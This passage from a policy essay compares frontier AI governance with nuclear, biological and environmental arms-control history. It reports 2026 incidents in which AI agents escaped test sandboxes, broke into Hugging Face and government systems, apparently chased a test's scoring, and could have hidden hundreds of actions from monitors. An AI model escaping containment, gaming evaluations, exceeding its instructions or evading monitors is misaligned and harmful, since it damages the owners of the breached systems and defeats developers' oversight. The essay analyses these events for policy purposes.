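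He would like them to play Stag Hunt instead. In that game, two hunters can work together to catch a stag, which represents the huge benefits of AI, or one can desert the other to catch a rabbit. A hunter gains less by deserting than by cooperating, so T is smaller than R and cooperation needs no threat of punishment. Each hunter only needs enough confidence that the other will stay. Inspections could provide some of that confidence, but first both governments would have to believe that a lead in AI was worth less than safe progress together.

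### Ten months in nuclear time and in AI time

AI can change a great deal in ten months, which is about how long it took after the Cuban missile crisis for the superpowers to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a treaty they had already been negotiating for years.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using METR's stricter measure of 80 per cent success.

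| Doubling time | Growth in task length over ten months |
|---|---|
| 89 days | about 11 times |
| 4.2 months | about 5 times |
| 196 days | about 3 times |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced its results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tests had too few tasks of that length, so the trend among the most capable systems is uncertain. A system that can work on a task for twice as long is also not necessarily twice as dangerous. But even at the slowest rate in the table, AI would become noticeably more capable while diplomats were negotiating over it.

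Nuclear technology also moved quickly at first. Less than nine years after Hiroshima, the United States exploded a bomb about 1,000 times as powerful, and its stockpile doubled roughly every 20 months during the 1950s. Diplomats lagged then too, and did not reach the first agreements until 1963, when the hydrogen bomb was already a familiar weapon. The nuclear record therefore gives little evidence that governments can agree on limits while a technology is still changing fast.

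Governments can act faster in a crisis than in a negotiation. Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the Cuban crisis two weeks after an American plane photographed the missile sites. For MAIM to work, a government would have to detect a recursion, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage before the recursion produced a decisive lead. Abecassis, in MIRI's critique, fears that a recursion could produce that lead in only days or weeks, in which case even a response as fast as Kennedy's might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that governments could choose an earlier trigger if they had less time. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate has been tested. An earlier trigger would be safer only if governments could distinguish it from ordinary research. Otherwise, it would bring back the problem of false alarms.

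AI's physical infrastructure changes much more slowly than the models, which is the best reply to the speed objection. Companies take years to build chip factories and power plants, and satellites can monitor the construction. An agreement could therefore limit data centres and the supply of chips without describing each new model, much as SALT I froze the number of missile launchers without limiting the warheads they carried.

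A similar gap would weaken a limit on data centres, because a company that already had a large one could begin a recursion without building any more. Limits on hardware would give governments the most time if they came into force before anyone had enough computing power for a recursion. If some companies already have enough, their rivals would also need to find out, perhaps within weeks, what those companies were doing with it.

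## 2026: AI incidents as warnings, and the response to them

A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger clear but is not itself a global catastrophe. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into company and government computer systems. They did little damage, but the response over the following months is some evidence of how people react to a small warning shot from AI.

### What the agents did

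On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials for the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data.

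Five days later, OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused the breach while it was testing their hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026). METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system also got into four other public services.

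Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* cites news from September that an OpenAI model had hacked into Medicare, the Australian government's healthcare portal.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes milder cases in the United States. Agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department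 website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The incidents caused no known deaths or injuries. The known harm is exposed data and credentials, plus the cost of investigating and repairing the systems. None seems to have come near the threshold that Casper and his co-authors set for a major attack.

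### Comparing the breach with Hiroshima

The Hugging Face breach was a much weaker demonstration than the bombing of a city. It left no ruins to photograph and no survivors for a writer like Hersey to write about. Unlike the first atomic bombs, it also gave people no way to estimate how much damage a more powerful version could do.

In some ways the breach was closer to the demonstration of the bomb in an uninhabited place that Franck and his colleagues had wanted in 1945. The breach showed that agents could escape a sealed environment, coordinate with one another and attack a real company without anyone telling them to. It also showed how little their developer, OpenAI, knew. The company's technical report says it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim went public.

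The incidents are therefore evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, which is one part of the case for taking AI risk seriously. They provide much less evidence about how destructive a loss of control could be. The closest nuclear parallel is a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979, when data from a test entered a live system. The AI companies disclosed their incidents within days or months, however, whereas governments kept many of the Cold War's close calls secret for decades.

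### Pauses and promises by the companies

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, then stopped training its most capable models again in September. Condon reports that it announced the second pause hours after disclosing the incidents on American government websites. OpenAI later gave a different cause for the pause, saying that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

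OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes what the company did during the pause. Teams of agents tried to break out of their sealed environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

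Outside evaluators had found other weaknesses. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

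Both pauses were real, and the repairs stayed in place after the pauses ended. But the pauses applied only to OpenAI, which decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. The company expects to pause again as new problems appear, so it seems to treat pauses as a form of maintenance.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He called for developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also endorsed the essay.

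A company can take the first of these steps alone, but coordinating the pace of development requires its rivals to slow down too. In prisoner's dilemma terms, Amodei was asking the other players to hold back while each could still gain by racing. The promises had not led to an industry-wide slowdown by early December, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the companies as still pressing ahead with more advanced models.

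### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI, which Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force, but Washington had not done so by early December.

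The companies have at least set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the schedule they agreed with the White House on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By the same date, the companies are to announce how they will check that models do not enter digital systems in unexpected ways.
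- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The second commitment directly addresses the summer's failure, which suggests that the incidents influenced the accord. The accord's weakness is that each company hires its own auditor, and the government has no legal power to punish companies that miss deadlines. By December, the accord was still too new for anyone to know whether it would last.

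Congress was slower. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged in mid-September that there was essentially no time left to act before the November elections. The Democrats then won both houses. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills and not of rogue agents. In a September AP-NORC poll that asked about AI more directly, 64 per cent of Americans said it was developing too fast.

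Lawmakers' proposals include compulsory incident reports, continuous independent testing and a "kill switch" to stop a system after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. But members had not agreed on which ideas to put into law, and Trump could still veto a bill.

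Some binding rules appeared that autumn, but for other purposes. Voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from using restricted American chips through rented data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues describe the rule alongside a suspected espionage case involving Nvidia that had increased demands for tighter export controls. Rivalry with China therefore led to a binding federal rule within weeks, after the agents' break-ins had led only to voluntary commitments.

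In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, openly modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement won a non-binding resolution in the House of Representatives in 1983 but never got a freeze. Reagan signed a treaty to destroy missiles in 1987, and historians disagree about how much the protests influenced him.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

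The United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue, so the White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing called it the "AI" dialogue.

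According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wants to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems. This would be useful if an escaped AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, because the victim could mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

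The governments announced the channel less than three months after the Hugging Face breach, while the superpowers took eight months after the Cuban crisis to agree on the hotline. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of the AI talks, because the hotline agreement specified the link in detail, whereas the September announcements promised only to establish a channel. Like the hotline, the channel would not require either side to give up any capability.

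Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but both are statements by leaders that are not backed by inspections.

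Trump and Xi's agreement at the meeting was limited. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and China was threatening to retaliate against the new chip restrictions.

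### When other disasters led to agreements

The events of 2026 can be compared with earlier shocks, such as the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The accident released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning, and in December the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its members' plants and compare their performance. Other governments studied the accident but signed no new treaty in response.

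Chernobyl, by contrast, led to new international agreements. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, radioactive material spread across Europe. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the material two days later. Within five months, governments working through the IAEA had adopted two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

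The ozone treaty took longer and began without a disaster. In 1974 two chemists proposed that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Companies resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then the UN's environment programme had prepared the negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had developed substitutes it could sell. Countries have since cut their use of the gases by 98 per cent from 1990 levels.

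COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took until 2025 to adopt a pandemic treaty. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, the United States has stayed out, and negotiators left the terms for sharing dangerous pathogens unfinished.

Five conditions help explain the difference: an existing institution could bring governments together, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests aligned, and a workable remedy was ready. The table gives rough judgements of how far each event met them.

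| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Remedy ready | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Weakly | Mainly domestic | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty after two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties within five months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Limited treaty after five years |
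| AI incidents, 2026 | No | Yes | Slight | No | Partly | Promise of a channel and talks |

The clearest thing about the AI incidents is their cause, which is known only because OpenAI identified its own models. A criminal group running the agents would have had no reason to come forward. The Australian case crossed a border but apparently did little harm. National institutes can test AI systems, but no international agency for AI has the IAEA's expertise or its standing with rival governments. Auditors and incident reports can provide a partial remedy, but inspectors still lack a reliable way to verify limits on training.

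The largest obstacle is that the governments' interests diverge. Trump thinks a slowdown would make the United States lose its lead. Homeland Security Newswire says China has read the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve that lead, much as the Soviet Union read the Baruch Plan.

Hiroshima would have scored badly on the same five conditions. Its cause was obvious, but the United Nations was new, the direct harm fell on one country, the superpowers distrusted each other, and nobody had a workable inspection system. We would therefore expect international control to fail, as it did in 1946.

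The four historical cases are still a weak basis for prediction. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The ozone hole and Chernobyl met nearly all the conditions, so they cannot show which ones mattered most. People also choose and score such cases knowing how they ended. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, perhaps because the main treaties already existed.

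Three Mile Island is probably the closest parallel to the AI incidents of 2026. Both did little physical harm and led mainly to domestic measures and self-regulation. That is moderately encouraging, since the institute that the nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island became the model for a worldwide association of plant operators after Chernobyl. But the institute worked alongside a government regulator that could shut down a plant, and the White House Accord has no equivalent regulator.

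### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have also restrained a technology without a shock like Hiroshima. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

There had been smaller shocks. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, but the United States protected those responsible from prosecution in exchange for their data, so the crimes had little influence on Western opinion. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and the incident increased opposition to both chemical and biological weapons.

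Nixon made the more important decision in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with a nuclear arsenal. They also feared that poorer states could make them cheaply. A ban would weaken the United States little and might discourage other countries from making them.

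The Biological Weapons Convention shows that leaders can give up a dangerous technology because of forecasts and self-interest. It also shows the risk of agreements without inspection, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. The accident was a warning, but it could not lead to stronger rules while its cause was in dispute.

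The convention supports the view that governments need not wait for a catastrophe before acting on AI. The analogy is imperfect, because Nixon was giving up a weapon that his generals could do without, whereas companies and governments expect great wealth and power from frontier AI.

### Whether a disaster would help

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yudkowsky reject the idea of waiting, calling it a fantasy that a large enough shock would bring the world to its senses. They point to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They think the mere possibility that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak should have been enough to justify banning the riskiest experiments. But governments had not agreed on a worldwide ban by August 2025, and the issue had become more partisan.

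Their other example is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. An AI disaster could similarly help people who already had a plan to stop superintelligence, or just as easily help a company that wanted to build a more powerful system for defence.

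Soares and Yudkowsky also described the reaction to early warning signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, as a collective shrug. The response in 2026 was stronger. A leading company stopped training twice, two rival governments agreed to talk, and AI became an election issue. But events better supported their doubts about whether shocks lead to effective rules. By early December, neither Congress nor the two governments had adopted binding limits on frontier AI in response.

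Their deeper objection is that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write, so any disaster that people survived would come from a weaker system. People might respond by fixing that system's particular faults, or by building a more intelligent one that seemed less likely to make the same mistake.

A simple calculation shows what this means for policy. Let w be the probability that a survivable warning comes before a fatal disaster, and r the probability that governments respond to it well enough. If they wait, the chance that they act in time is

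w × r.

If they start now, they have some chance d of succeeding before any disaster, and their preparations may raise the chance of a good response to r′. The total becomes

d + (1 − d) × w × r′.

With illustrative values of 0.5 for w and 0.4 for r, waiting works 20 per cent of the time. If d is 0.1 and r′ is 0.6, starting now works 37 per cent of the time. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right that the fatal system would come without a usable warning, w is close to zero and nearly all the chance of success comes from d. Hinton expects that an AI "Chernobyl" would sober world leaders, which requires both w and r to be high.

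The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that w is not zero, because they showed developers losing control of systems that were too weak to cause a catastrophe. The first atomic bombs also gave people a chance to learn before the superpowers built arsenals that might end civilisation. Unlike a bomb, however, an AI system may be able to conceal what it has done. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. If reports of rogue agents became rare, developers would have to work out whether their systems had become safer or better at avoiding detection.
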